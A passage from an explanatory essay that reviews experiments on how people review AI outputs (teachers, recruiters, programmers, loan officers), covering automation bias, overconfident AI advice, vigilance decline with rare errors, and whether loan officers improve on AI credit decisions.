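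A weight of one half is about right for two independent and equally accurate judges, but too low if the AI is much better. Some of the 7% may also be unrelated to the AI, because experts who look at the same image two weeks apart don't always give the same answer.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether a wrong answer influences people more when it seems to come from a machine. They showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. About half of the teachers saw work with four of five answers right, which deserved an 8, so the proposed grade was harsh. The others saw work with only one right answer, which deserved a 2, so the proposed grade was lenient. A random label attributed the 5 to a colleague or an AI grading system, and the teachers then gave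 their own grades.

The harsh grade was three points from the fair one. Teachers who saw it ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade if the label named a colleague, and 1.58 points if it named the AI, so the wrong grade had a large effect under either label. The average distance was 14% larger under the AI label. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% difference, after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds and where they taught. When the proposed grade was lenient, the label made no significant difference.

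In lending, the closest equivalent to a harsh grade is a mistaken refusal. If loan officers behave like these teachers, they will be slowest to correct mistaken refusals. A bank is also least likely to discover these errors, because it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

It isn't clear why harshness mattered. Teachers who rated the grader's ability more highly let more of the error stand, so Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. But the teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own grades, so they may have been justifying those grades. They also rated the AI as less able than the colleague, on average, even when the grade was harsh.

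### Skipping the check

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Checking takes only a few seconds. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10, and the total would be $1.20.

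The three experiments had 1,372 participants, including a small extra online sample. Each person answered seven questions, and those with access to ChatGPT could choose whether to consult it on each one. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to about half of the questions and the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to the rest.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Without AI | AI had the right answer | AI had the wrong answer |
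| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, with pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

When people consulted the AI and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time in the first experiment and 73.2% of the time across all three experiments. In the first experiment, people consulted the AI on only 53% of the questions it would get wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all such questions.

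Even that figure overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have made the same tempting mistake without it. Accuracy was 14.3 points lower when the AI had the wrong answer than when people had no AI. If the AI affected only the questions on which people consulted it, they gave about 27 fewer right answers for every 100 consultations in which it was wrong. People followed the AI in about 80 of those 100, so in most of those 80 they would probably have been wrong anyway.

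Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. However, they did not observe how closely people scrutinised the answers. They counted anyone who consulted the AI and followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, including people who worked through the problem and reached the same wrong answer themselves.

The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per question. They did not follow wrong answers any more often than people without a limit (72% against 75% of consultations), but they got fewer questions right. Time pressure seems instead to have made people less likely to find the right answer when they overrode the AI. In an analysis that pooled the experiments, people under time pressure rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one in only 6% of the consultations where the AI was wrong, about 12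 points less than without the pressure. In another 14% they rejected it and were still wrong. A fraud analyst with a long queue might likewise notice that something is wrong with an alert but not have time to work out what.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. When they consulted the AI, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also rejected fewer of its right answers (8% against 12%). Their signal detection sensitivity, $d'$, was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 in the control group. So pay and feedback together made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two, because every participant got both or neither.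 Even with both, participants still followed 58% of the wrong answers the AI gave them.

Making it more work to reject the AI has a different effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowdworkers check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers told participants that an AI had extracted the figures, but they had prepared the figures themselves and put errors in four of the seven that counted towards the results. Half of the participants only had to mark each figure as right or wrong. The other half also had to type in the correct value for any they marked as wrong.

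The people with the extra step let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the people without it, and there was no difference in a regression with more controls. The extra work seems to have made people want more evidence before objecting, without making them worse at the task. A bank that demands a written justification for every override could expect fewer overrides, both good and bad. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would react this way but did not test it.

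Participants missed some errors for reasons other than a lack of effort. They caught 82% of the figures with a spelling or digit error and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the reporting rules, although the rules were on the screen. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds). A reviewer who doesn't understand the rule that the AI has broken can read the file carefully and still approve the mistake.

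Participants' attitudes toward AI mattered more than effort or pay. A week earlier, about 1,200 of them had answered a survey on their views of AI. Those who viewed it favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% had no meaningful effect.

Sceptical reviewers have an advantage when most of the figures are wrong, so this result doesn't show that a bank needs them. Suppose, in an invented example, that a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 35% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly rejects 25%. If four in seven figures are wrong, the sceptic is 68% accurate and the enthusiast 66%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic's accuracy falls to 65% and the enthusiast's rises to 74%.

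### Borrowed confidence

Following a wrong AI answer does less damage if the reviewer stays unsure, because an unsure reviewer can escalate the case. But access to an AI tends to raise people's confidence whether or not the AI is right. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, people with an AI were on average 77% confident in their answers, compared with 65% for people without one. Those who got more wrong answers from the AI were not significantly less confident. The third experiment measured confidence after each question, and confidence was about the same whether the AI had been right or wrong.

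Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied something closer to escalation, which was whether people would decline to answer a question. In five experiments with 3,132 people, participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle a character drives, and could always decline to answer. Some had advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

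In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. The drop was similar when the advice appeared automatically instead of on request. People who saw it declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people without AI.

The second main experiment also measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI raised confidence from 30 to 76 but cut the share of questions that people answered correctly from 28% to 10%, so it must have replaced some right answers as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. Confidence rose partly because fewer people declined to answer, but only 17% of responses without AI were refusals to answer, far too few to explain the whole rise.

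Some participants also had money at stake. They gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining, so it was worth answering only if they thought they were more likely right than wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI lost about 1.3 cents per question, and people with AI lost about 6.4 cents. The stakes made people with AI more accurate (17% instead of 10%), but they still declined only 2% of the questions. In the two later experiments, where participants got a reminder of the stakes before every question, people with AI declined 7% or 8%, compared with about 40% for people without AI.

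Escalating a loan file differs from admitting ignorance about a film, partly because a senior colleague will read the file. Still, the result suggests that a bank can't rely on loan officers to escalate the files the model gets wrong, because the model's answer may remove the doubt that would have led them to escalate.

### When the AI sounds certain

A credit model usually reports risk as a number, but a language model that writes a credit memo also conveys certainty through its wording. Language models often express high certainty in answers that are wrong, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends this finding from English to French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. People also rely on these overconfident answers, though how much they do so varies by language.

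In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024), people overestimated the accuracy of language models when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the explanations reflected the model's internal confidence, people judged its accuracy better and were better at telling its right answers from wrong ones.

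An AI's certainty can also affect how sure people are of their own decisions. In an experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. They were about 0.25 points more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only about 0.14 points more confident when its advice was right than when it was wrong. Both differences are small, but they suggest that the AI's certainty influenced participants' confidence more than its correctness did.

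Making the AI sound less certain doesn't necessarily help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. Hedging can only help people choose between answers if it appears more often on the wrong ones. The paper also cites research in which the accuracy people had observed affected whether they accepted an AI's advice more than its stated confidence did. An officer who has seen a model be right for months may therefore pay little attention to its hedges.

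Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer can even increase reliance on the AI. In the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with the AI more often when the display showed uncertainty for individual tokens (words or word fragments). When it showed uncertainty for the relations within an answer, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

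An AI can also withhold advice when it is unsure. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues gave people personal finance decisions and an AI that either always advised them or sometimes withheld its advice. People who considered themselves financial experts accepted more of the advice they received when the AI sometimes withheld it, while people who considered themselves novices tended to accept less. The self-rated experts also found the selective AI less tiring, which seems to explain much of the difference. But the advice was always sound, so the experiment doesn't show whether a selective AI would also make experts more likely to accept bad advice. It might, because they could assume that an AI that sometimes withholds advice must be right when it gives it.

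### Is it rational to defer to an AI that is usually right?

Checking takes time, and a bank would not use a model that was wrong half the time. If the model is right on 95 files in 100 and the officer would be right on 65, accepting all of the model's decisions may be her best option, even though some errors will get through. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a statistically superior system may be optimal.

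Their results support the objection more than one might expect. In the first experiment, people with AI averaged about 51% correct across the two kinds of question, compared with 46% for people without it, even though the AI was wrong about half the time. The AI helped more when it was right than it hurt when it was wrong, so access to it would have raised accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. For people who had pay and feedback, and who did much better alone, it would have had to be right more than about 53% of the time.

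Whether a reviewer should check a case depends on how often the AI is wrong. If $e$ is the AI's error rate, and $H$ and $FA$ are the shares of wrong and right outputs that the reviewer rejects, checking is worthwhile when

$$e \cdot H \cdot L_{miss} > (1-e) \cdot FA \cdot L_{false} + k,$$

where $L_{miss}$ is the cost of a missed error, $L_{false}$ the cost of rejecting a correct output, and $k$ the cost of checking one case. Take the cautious reviewer from the signal detection example, who catches half of the AI's errors and rejects 4% of its correct outputs. If the AI is wrong on 50 cases in 1,000, she prevents 25 errors and creates 38. When both kinds of error cost the same, she does harm even if her time is free. If the AI is wrong on 500 cases in 1,000, she prevents 250 errors and creates only 20.

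So an experiment in which the AI is wrong about half the time can't show that people are wrong to defer to an AI that is usually right. The disagreement is also partly about what "appropriate reliance" means. Raees and Papangelis use a definition that requires people to tell right advice from wrong advice, so someone who accepts all advice doesn't meet it, even if nothing else they could do would be more accurate.

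What these experiments can show is whether people use the evidence they have about the case in front of them. They differ in how well they do this:

| Experiment | AI answers that were wrong | Could people learn how often the AI was wrong? | Could they easily check its answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goulas and colleagues | The only one each teacher saw | No | Yes |
| Shaw and Nave | About half | With feedback, in experiment 3 | Yes, with some thought |
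| Beck and colleagues | 4 of the 7 scored | Only by noticing errors | Depended on the error |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Almost all | Only by noticing errors | Not from memory |

The teachers provide the clearest answer. A list beside the student's work marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, so the teachers only had to count. When checking takes almost no effort and almost never leads to a false alarm, it is worthwhile at any error rate, so the AI's reputation shouldn't matter. Yet the teachers corrected less of the harsh error when the label named the AI. Some may have believed that a grade should reflect more than a count of right answers, but that would apply equally to a colleague's grade. This is good evidence that some deference is irrational, although the AI label moved grades by only 0.2 to 0.3 points out of 10.

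In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants followed most of the wrong answers they received, even though they found out after each question whether they had been right. This could still have been rational if they started with enough confidence in ChatGPT. Suppose someone's initial confidence was equivalent to having seen it get 19 out of 20 answers right. After three right answers and three wrong ones, they should put its accuracy at 22 in 26, or 85%, which is well above the 64% that people with pay and feedback achieved without AI. The better evidence against rational deference is that people rejected wrong answers twice as often when they had pay and feedback. People could evidently spot many of the errors, so some in the control group probably weren't trying very hard.

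Deference in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments could have been sensible delegation, although they argue that it can't have been because the advice was usually wrong. Participants had no reason to suspect that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. When the researchers tried the questions on three leading models, the models were often right on all but the hardest question. However, people asked for advice less often when they had money at stake (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in one experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in another). If they had thought the AI knew better than they did, they should have asked at least as often with money at stake, so some of their deference was probably for convenience.

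Beck and colleagues varied whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and this had no meaningful effect on how people treated the next seven. Reviewers who kept track of the AI's accuracy should have become more suspicious after three errors in a row. But participants had to notice the errors themselves, so they may have missed them rather than failed to learn from them.

Even when deferring to an AI is rational on average, it may not be rational for a particular kind of case. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) warns that people who see an AI do one task well may assume it has a general ability that carries over to other tasks, as it often would in a person. A model that is 95% accurate across all applicants could be much less accurate on small shops whose street was closed for three months. The officer's reason to defer is therefore only as strong as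 the bank's evidence that the model is accurate on similar applicants.

A direct test of the objection would need an AI that is correct about 95% of the time, participants who know this, and a stated penalty for each kind of error. Each participant would have to review many cases, because someone who reviewed 40 would see only about two errors.

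## Why do reviewers stop noticing rare errors?

Suppose the bank improves its credit model until it is wrong on only 1 file in 100. The loan officer now reads file after file without finding anything to correct, and she starts to miss errors she would have caught when they were common. Her attention may be fading as the hours pass. The errors may be harder to notice because they are rare, even when she is fresh. Or she may have decided, perhaps sensibly, that looking hard is no longer worth the effort. The cause matters because a break would help if she is tired, but not if she has decided to look less.

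American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports that 34% of 230 US bank professionals surveyed named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, ahead of misaligned incentives (27%) and a skills gap (21%). The survey measured concern, not how often reviewers miss errors.

### Most overrides are wrong when errors are rare

Take an officer who catches 80% of the AI's errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct outputs. She is good at this, with a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 2.5. If the AI is wrong on 1% of 1,000 files, she finds 8 of the 10 errors and makes about 50 bad overrides, so only 14% of her overrides are right. Her skill is the same in every row of this table:

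| AI error rate | Errors caught in 1,000 files | Bad overrides | Share of overrides that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 1% | 8 | 50 | 14% |

The AI has improved and the reviewer hasn't adjusted, though a manager who saw only the last row might think she had become careless. At a 1% error rate, her checking does more good than harm only if a missed error does over six times as much harm as a bad override, even without counting the time she spends.

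She could do better by wanting stronger evidence before she objects. Objecting pays when the probability that the AI is wrong, times the cost of a miss, is greater than the probability that it is right, times the cost of a false alarm. Before she opens the file, the odds that the AI is wrong are $e/(1-e)$, where $e$ is its error rate. Reading the file multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the AI were wrong than if it were right. So she should object when the likelihood ratio is above

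$$\beta^* = \frac{1-e}{e} \times \frac{L_{false}}{L_{miss}}.$$

The matching value of the criterion $c$ is $\ln(\beta^*)/d'$, under the usual assumption that the evidence varies equally for right and wrong outputs.

If both mistakes cost the same and the AI is wrong half the time, $\beta^*$ is 1, and an officer with this $d'$ should catch 89% of errors. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, $\beta^*$ is 99. In 1,000 decisions, she should then catch only about 3 of the 10 errors and wrongly override 1 correct decision. That leaves about 8 wrong decisions, compared with 10 if she accepted everything and about 52 if she kept her old threshold. A reviewer can therefore miss most rare errors and still do as well as her ability allows.

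This depends heavily on the relative costs of the two mistakes. Her old threshold would be about right if a missed error cost 36 times as much as a bad override. That ratio is plausible in lending, where wrongly approving a loan can lose the whole principal and wrongly refusing one loses only the profit.

### Telling a higher threshold from lost ability

Suppose the officer's catch rate falls from 80% to 60%. The number of errors she catches can't tell the bank why, but the number of correct outputs she rejects can help:

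| What changed | Errors caught, out of 10 | Correct outputs rejected, out of 990 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 8 | 50 |
| She wants more evidence before objecting | 6 | 13 |
| She is worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones | 6 | 144 |
| She approves a quarter of the files without reading them | 6 | 37 |

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain the logic behind the second and third rows. A stricter threshold lowers both hits and false alarms, while a loss of sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms. They also note that if a reviewer hardly ever objects to correct outputs, her false alarms can hardly fall, so a stricter threshold looks just like a loss of sensitivity.

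Skipping files can be mistaken for a change in sensitivity and criterion. The standard formulas would give the officer in the last row a $d'$ of about 2.0 instead of 2.5 and a stricter criterion, even though neither has changed on the files she reads.

### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers watched for the blips that marked German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Research Council, reports that these trained and motivated observers missed more and more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

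Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double step. This happened about 12 times in half an hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, and a session usually lasted two hours. Detection fell by about 10% after the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly. Later experiments found that this decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

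*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Psychologists still dispute whether people on a long watch lose the ability to see the signals.

Much of the early work suggested that people adopt a stricter threshold for reporting a signal. A 1977 summary concluded that this almost always happened, while sensitivity fell only sometimes, and by around 20% when it did. Then a 1995 analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity fell in most conditions. More recent critics replied that false alarms in such tasks are often so rare that a stricter threshold would produce the same results. When researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that allows for lapses,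 the evidence of lost sensitivity disappeared, and they instead found evidence that people had stopped responding for short periods. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to reject lost sensitivity altogether, but they accept that low false-alarm rates and lapses can both make sensitivity seem to fall when it hasn't.

Part of the decline may be sensible. People often start a monitoring task expecting more signals than there are, and they report fewer as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that found strong support for this explanation. A new loan officer who expects the AI to be wrong on 1 file in 10 should object less often once she learns the rate is 1 in 100.

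The vigilance decrement is probably a bigger problem for someone watching a live stream of payments than for a loan officer. A loan officer can still get tired, but the file stays on her screen until she decides, whereas a double step of the clock hand is over in a moment. Donald Broadbent, one of the founders of this research, concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. The clearest losses of sensitivity also came from tasks with a new event every two or three seconds, much faster than anyone reviews loans.

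### Targets that seldom appear

People also miss rare things when they don't have to keep watch for long. About two decades ago, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures for a target and varied how often one was present. When the share of pictures with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Each picture stayed up until the person answered, so this task is more like reviewing files than the clock task is.

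The effect also appears outside the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity can't account for all of these misses, because a tumour or a hidden weapon can be hard to see however often it turns up.

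Wolfe and colleagues first explained the effect as a shift in threshold, with people becoming readier to answer "absent". When they later tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. This fits their explanation because it also raised false alarms, as a lower threshold for answering "present" would. Eye-tracking studies suggest the explanation is more complicated. People often miss a rare target because they never look directly at it, and when they do look, they are more likely to dismiss it than they would a common one.

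*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) proposes another explanation. In the experiment, 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, knowing how rare the target was hardly improved their predictions of who would miss it.

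Dewis and colleagues don't conclude that mind wandering explains everything, with good reason. The statistical comparisons between the best models were close. People in the rare-target group reported more mind wandering after displays that contained a target, but not clearly more after empty displays, which made up 90% of what they saw. If long runs of empty displays were boring them, the difference should have shown up there too. Spotting the target may have made people more likely to say they had been concentrating, in which case some of the reported mind wandering would be a result of missing the target and not a cause. Rarity also made people quicker to answer that a display was empty, whereas mind wandering made them slightly slower. That suggests some people were simply giving up the search sooner.

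### Deciding to look less

Giving up sooner can be reasonable. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a worker who can either follow a machine's recommendation or put in effort to find the right answer. The worker checks only if the chance that the machine is wrong is greater than the effort of checking, measured as a fraction of the value of a right decision.

Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the worker, a wrong one is worth 0, and checking a case costs 0.10. If the machine is wrong on 25% of cases and the worker can't tell which ones, the worker checks every case and every decision is right. If the machine is wrong on only 5%, checking would cost more than it gains, so the worker checks nothing and 5% of decisions are wrong. Decisions are worse with the more accurate machine, though the worker is better off (0.95 per case instead of 0.90). Whether the employer is better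 off depends on how much more the errors cost it than they cost the worker. The employer could pay the worker to keep checking, but the rarer the errors, the more it must pay for each one found.

Dell'Acqua assumes in his model that a worker who makes the effort always gets the right answer. He chose this strong assumption to keep the mathematics simple, but the recruiters in his experiment were right only 72% of the time without AI.

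In that experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 job applications for a software engineering post and decided whom to interview. They were to judge applicants only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua could score their judgments because he had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's skills. He paid the recruiters their hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications came with feedback. The main results cover the other 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

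Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI, an AI that was about 75% accurate, one that was about 85% accurate, or a "perfect" AI. According to his paper, the perfect AI displayed the right answers, but he told recruiters it was "more than 99%" accurate. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes it as approximately 99% accurate. The figures in the table are his estimated effects added to the averages for recruiters without AI.

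| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Decisions that were right | Seconds per application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | n/a | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

The strongest result is that recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, although they didn't open significantly more sections of it. Despite the extra time, the two groups' accuracy differed by only one point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which gave more credit for confident right answers, the group with the weaker AI did better, but the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). More experienced recruiters accounted for most of that advantage.

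Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same numbers, that recruiters relied on the AI too little. Accepting every recommendation from the 85% AI would have given 85% accuracy, but recruiters overrode it so often that they scored more than ten points lower. They also overrode about 15% of the perfect AI's recommendations, even though they had been told that it was almost never wrong. Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the percentage. Recruiters were told that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some mistakes", so the wording may have caused the difference in effort.

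Retellings have also exaggerated the result. Recruiters with high-quality AI were correct about two percentage points more often than recruiters with no AI, but Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, says they made worse decisions.

The experiment is decent evidence that professionals spend less time when they believe the AI is better, but weak evidence that spending less time made their decisions worse. It provides no evidence about errors as rare as 1%, because the 85%-accurate AI was still wrong on about one application in seven.

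### Programmers who felt sure

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how people checked an AI's work and how sure they felt afterwards. They gave 36 people who could program in Python six short tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible failure, where the code failed an automatic check and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, where the code passed the automatic check but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

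One silent defect was in code that added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, they were hardly more confident after fixing a defect (4.30 on average) than after missing one (4.12). Time was a better indicator, since participants took 10.8 minutes when they recognised a defect and 5.8 when they missed one.

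Few of the misses came from doing nothing. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the compulsory test:

- In 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 40 cases people tested something specific to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence that could have exposed the defect.
- In 5 of those 35 cases they had the evidence in front of them and didn't see what it meant.

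Advanced programmers fixed 57% of defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no difference. The share of defects fixed also varied by task, from 8% in the hardest to 75% in the easiest. Much of what looks like poor vigilance may therefore be a lack of knowledge about where to look. For example, a loan officer who checks a file by rereading the applicant's name and the loan amount won't learn whether the model misread the accounts.

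After a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the defect came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This fits the idea that an obvious mistake makes people look harder and a single good result makes them relax. If so, catching one error would do almost nothing to help a reviewer catch the next when the AI is right 99 times in between.

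But only six people had the correct task in between, and they supplied all 11 cases. Had they fixed three more defects, their rate would have been 36%, close to the 39% for silent defects overall. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.046). It remains after adjusting for how hard each task was, but it is one of many comparisons in the paper. Across the whole study, people were no better at finding silent defects that came after a visible failure than those that came before one (40% and 39%). The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent, since 40% of 35 is 14 but the two groups add up to 13. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, which seems right. Four of the six tasks contained a mistake, so the experiment shows how quickly people might relax but doesn't test how they behave when errors are rare.

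### Errors that the reviewer never hears about

Often nobody tells a reviewer about the errors she misses. Suppose there are 10 errors in 1,000 files and she catches 3. As far as she can tell, the AI made only 3 errors and she caught them all. She and the AI both appear more accurate to her when she misses more errors.

This can also make her worse at the job. If she judges the AI's error rate by the errors she has caught, she will set her threshold too high, catch fewer errors, and then think the AI is even better. Suppose two officers use the formula for $\beta^*$ and reset their thresholds after each large batch of files. The true error rate is always 1%, a missed error is 36 times as bad as a wrong override, and both officers find out which of their overrides were right. The officer with a $d'$ of 2.5 starts by catching 80% of errors and soon settles at 77%. The officer with a $d'$ of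 1.5 catches 53% in the first batch, then 36%, 27% and 21%, and she keeps getting worse even though her ability to read a file never changes and she responds sensibly to everything she sees.

Real reviewers hear about some of the errors they miss, such as approved loans that default, but not about mistaken refusals like the bakery's. Fraud analysts can hear about more of their missed errors, but only if someone passes customers' complaints back to them.

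Even then, hearing about misses may not make people less sure of themselves. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. One participant reported checking more thoroughly after failing a task they had felt good about, although practice may explain some of the improvement. Average confidence on the silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so participants had still not learned how much they missed, which was about half of the defects.

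## Do loan officers improve on AI credit decisions?

Loan officers can improve on an AI's credit decisions, mainly when they have information about the borrower that the model lacks. But the gains are hard to measure, because a lender seldom learns what would have happened if it had made the opposite decision.

### What a lender never finds out

A loan officer can lower a bank's default rate by refusing applicants the bank would have profited from lending to. Suppose the bank's model recommends lending to 800 applicants, of whom 40 (5%) would default, and an officer refuses 100 of them, including 7 who would have defaulted. The default rate on the loans the bank makes falls to 4.7% (33 out of 700), so she seems to have improved on the model. The applicants she refused would have defaulted at a rate of 7%, though, and lending to them would have been profitable because the bank's limit is 8%.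 The bank can't discover this because it never made the loans. An officer who approves too many bad applicants is easier to catch because the bank has a record of the defaults.

Officers also choose which cases to change, and this distorts comparisons with the rest. If loans that the model refused but officers approved default at 7%, and the bank's other loans default at 4%, the approvals may still have been good decisions, since the model had scored those borrowers as worse risks. To avoid this problem, researchers have randomised who gets discretion or what officers see, estimated what the AI's terms would have earned, or used artificial loans whose outcomes are all known.

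### Facts the model doesn't have

Loan officers are unlikely to beat a good model at reading accounts. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* reports that a machine learning model substantially outperformed loan officers in processing hard information, meaning recorded data such as cash flows. The officers used only a few of the useful figures and concentrated on striking ones, such as large jumps in cash flow. But they used these as red flags to decide where to ask questions, and people are better than machines at gathering soft information. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that loans underwritten by machines had a 6.8% lower incidence of default than loans underwritten by people. The gap came mainly from complex loans and loans where the underwriters' interests conflicted most with the lender's.

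These comparisons set people against machines. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) instead tested what people add once they have a machine's advice, in an experiment with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. All used a service that scores customers with a neural network and recommends a credit limit for each one. In late 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the companies a slider for changing the recommended limit, and told them to use it if they had private information about a customer. The other half could still depart from the recommendations, and often did, but many had internal rules that restricted this.

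Deviations from the recommended limits grew by 18% more at companies with the slider than in the control group. These companies made many small cuts and a few large increases without lending more in total, and shifted credit towards customers with lower scores. Over the next two months, late payments in their portfolios fell by 13% more than in the control group's. The improvement came almost entirely from private firms with no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for listed firms or for private firms with accounts, perhaps because the model already had enough data on them.

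Some of the improvement could be regression to the mean, since the companies moved credit towards customers with low scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because the companies also raised limits for customers many suppliers were competing for, and those customers' payments got worse. Two months is also a short time to judge credit decisions, although trade credit is usually short-term.

Soft information may add less as models take in more data. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) describes a commercial bank where a scorecard gave each company a preliminary risk rating and a manager then set the final one. A machine learning model predicted the manager's final rating with over 95% accuracy, and managers seemed to use less discretion over time. These findings don't show that the managers were redundant, because the model's inputs included assessments of how well each company was run,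 and a bank may still need people to make those. And if managers seldom changed the preliminary rating, a program could predict most final ratings by repeating it.

### Small-business loans in China

The most detailed field evidence comes from *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers made its lending decisions until 2020, and an AI then made them alone until mid-2023, when the company brought officers back. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer cover high risks by charging more. Competition was also pushing it towards a wider range of businesses, for which soft information probably mattered more.

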